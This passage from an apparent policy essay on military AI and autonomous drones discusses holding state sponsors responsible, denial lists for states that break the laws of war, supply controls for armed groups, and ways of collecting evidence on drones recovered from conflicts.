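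A court may also have no power to hear the case. ACLED reported in 2026 that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply drone technology to the RSF, while Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply the Sudanese army. The Emirates denies arming the RSF. Sudan sued the Emirates under the Genocide Convention in March 2025. Two months later the ICJ removed the case from its list, without ruling on whether the accusations were true, because the Emirates had never accepted the court's jurisdiction under that treaty.

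AI could strengthen some claims against sponsors. A government that gives rebels rifles does not choose whom they shoot, but if it supplies drones that attack without a pilot and its engineers write the target profile, it chooses what kinds of things the drones attack. If the engineers also send a new target list before each operation, a court might reasonably treat this as effective control. No court has decided such a case, and a sponsor could avoid such a finding by letting the rebels load the list themselves.

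### States that break the law of war

Shanahan suggested non-proliferation measures against both states and armed groups that do not comply with IHL. Leaving states out would make an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement would then not address a large part of the harm. ACLED attributes 35% of violent incidents against civilians in 2025 to state forces, up from 20% in 2020. Non-state groups and mobs were responsible for about two-thirds of the incidents and 59% of the deaths.

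No existing body is well placed to judge which states to bar. The Security Council has the legal power, but each of its five permanent members could veto a decision against itself or its friends. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and the ICC tries individuals. The Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol on international wars provided for a fact-finding commission, which has existed since 1991. It has carried out only one investigation, in 2017, when the OSCE asked it to examine an explosion in eastern Ukraine. In 2019, Russia withdrew its acceptance of the commission.

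The Council's terrorism list suggests how a denial list might work. According to Security Council Report, France complained in February 2026 that the committee in charge had added only one name in three years. China and Pakistan wanted to add the Balochistan Liberation Army, but Britain, France and the United States reportedly blocked this, saying there was too little evidence linking the group to Islamic State or al-Qaida. The list requires such a link, so the three states may have been right. China has warned of double standards, while Russia accuses Western states of using counter-terrorism to compete for influence in Africa.

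If governments cannot agree on a list of terrorists, they are even less likely to agree on a list of states. Shanahan's criterion also doesn't specify how much lawbreaking would count. In a long war, soldiers on both sides are likely to commit some violations. The criterion could cover almost every army that fights if a single unlawful strike were enough, and almost none if it required a deliberate national policy.

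A supplier could also abuse a denial list to keep a commercial rival out of a market, or to weaken an enemy before a war. Governments could misuse the definition in resolution 1540 at home. If they had to criminalise "non-state" use of military AI, and the law defined such use loosely, they might prosecute an opposition group for filming police violence with a camera drone.

To reduce these risks, the supplier states could publish the evidence for each listing, limit the listing to equipment connected with the violation, and let it lapse after a year unless they renewed it. Since 2009, the terrorism list has had an independent ombudsperson who hears requests for removal and has helped many people get off it. Listed states could have a similar right to request removal. Even with these safeguards, a government could refuse to list an ally.

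A less ambitious option would keep states off any common list and let each supplier judge its own customers, as the Arms Trade Treaty does. Governments could still share an independent record of unlawful attacks and the weapons used in them. A supplier that sold more of the same weapon would then find it harder to claim it did not know about the attacks.

### What would help against armed groups

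Supply controls affect armed groups most directly, though they mainly limit the number and power of their weapons. In August 2026 the United Nations reported that its counter-terrorism staff were still working with countries to keep drones from non-state actors. These controls would have less effect on a group that makes its own drones, and governments would need jammers and other defences against it.

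A risk lexicon could stop an armed group from starting a war between states, though it would not restrain the group itself. Suppose a militia steals a surveillance drone from state A and flies it into state B. If the two governments have agreed on a term such as "unauthorised use", A can use it to report the theft and send the drone's serial number before B mistakes the flight for an attack. A state that sponsors the militia could misuse the term by calling its own drone stolen. B would have more reason to believe A if the report came before the drone crossed the border.

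A common assessment method would help armies decide which weapons need the strongest locks if it covered what would happen when a weapon was lost. Under the 2019 Geneva principle, states should already consider the risk of terrorists acquiring a weapon, but the principle includes no test for this, and Panwar's ranking leaves terrorism out. Assessors could ask how easily a group could carry the weapon away, whether it would work without its usual crew, and whether the owner could disable it. A gun that defends an air base might then rank low because it is too heavy to steal, while a small drone that attacks people might rank far above a Harpy, which attacks only radars.

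Better evidence could settle much of the dispute over supply. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research trace weapons found in war zones. Suppose investigators examined 300 drones recovered from armed groups in several countries and found that 240 were civilian models or home-made. Controls on military exports could then have affected at most 60 of them. If instead 200 came from government stocks, guarding depots and putting pressure on sponsors would deserve most of the effort. The sample would have to include failed and captured drones, not just fragments of exploded ones.

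The same wreckage could show whether armed groups have begun to use autonomous weapons. Examiners would need to look for targeting software and check whether anyone had switched it on, since a person may have flown the drone throughout, even if it could track a lorry by itself. Monitors would also have to agree on what counts as one attack. Otherwise, attacks in a country could appear to increase only because its defence ministry had changed how it counts them.

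Researchers could test promises by armed groups in a similar way, by comparing groups that signed a deed on drones with similar groups that did not, before and after the signing. If the share of attacks that hit civilians fell from 30% to 15% among signatories and from 30% to 28% among the others, the deed might account for up to 13 percentage points of the signatories' improvement. But if signatories had been improving just as fast before they signed, the deed probably made little difference.
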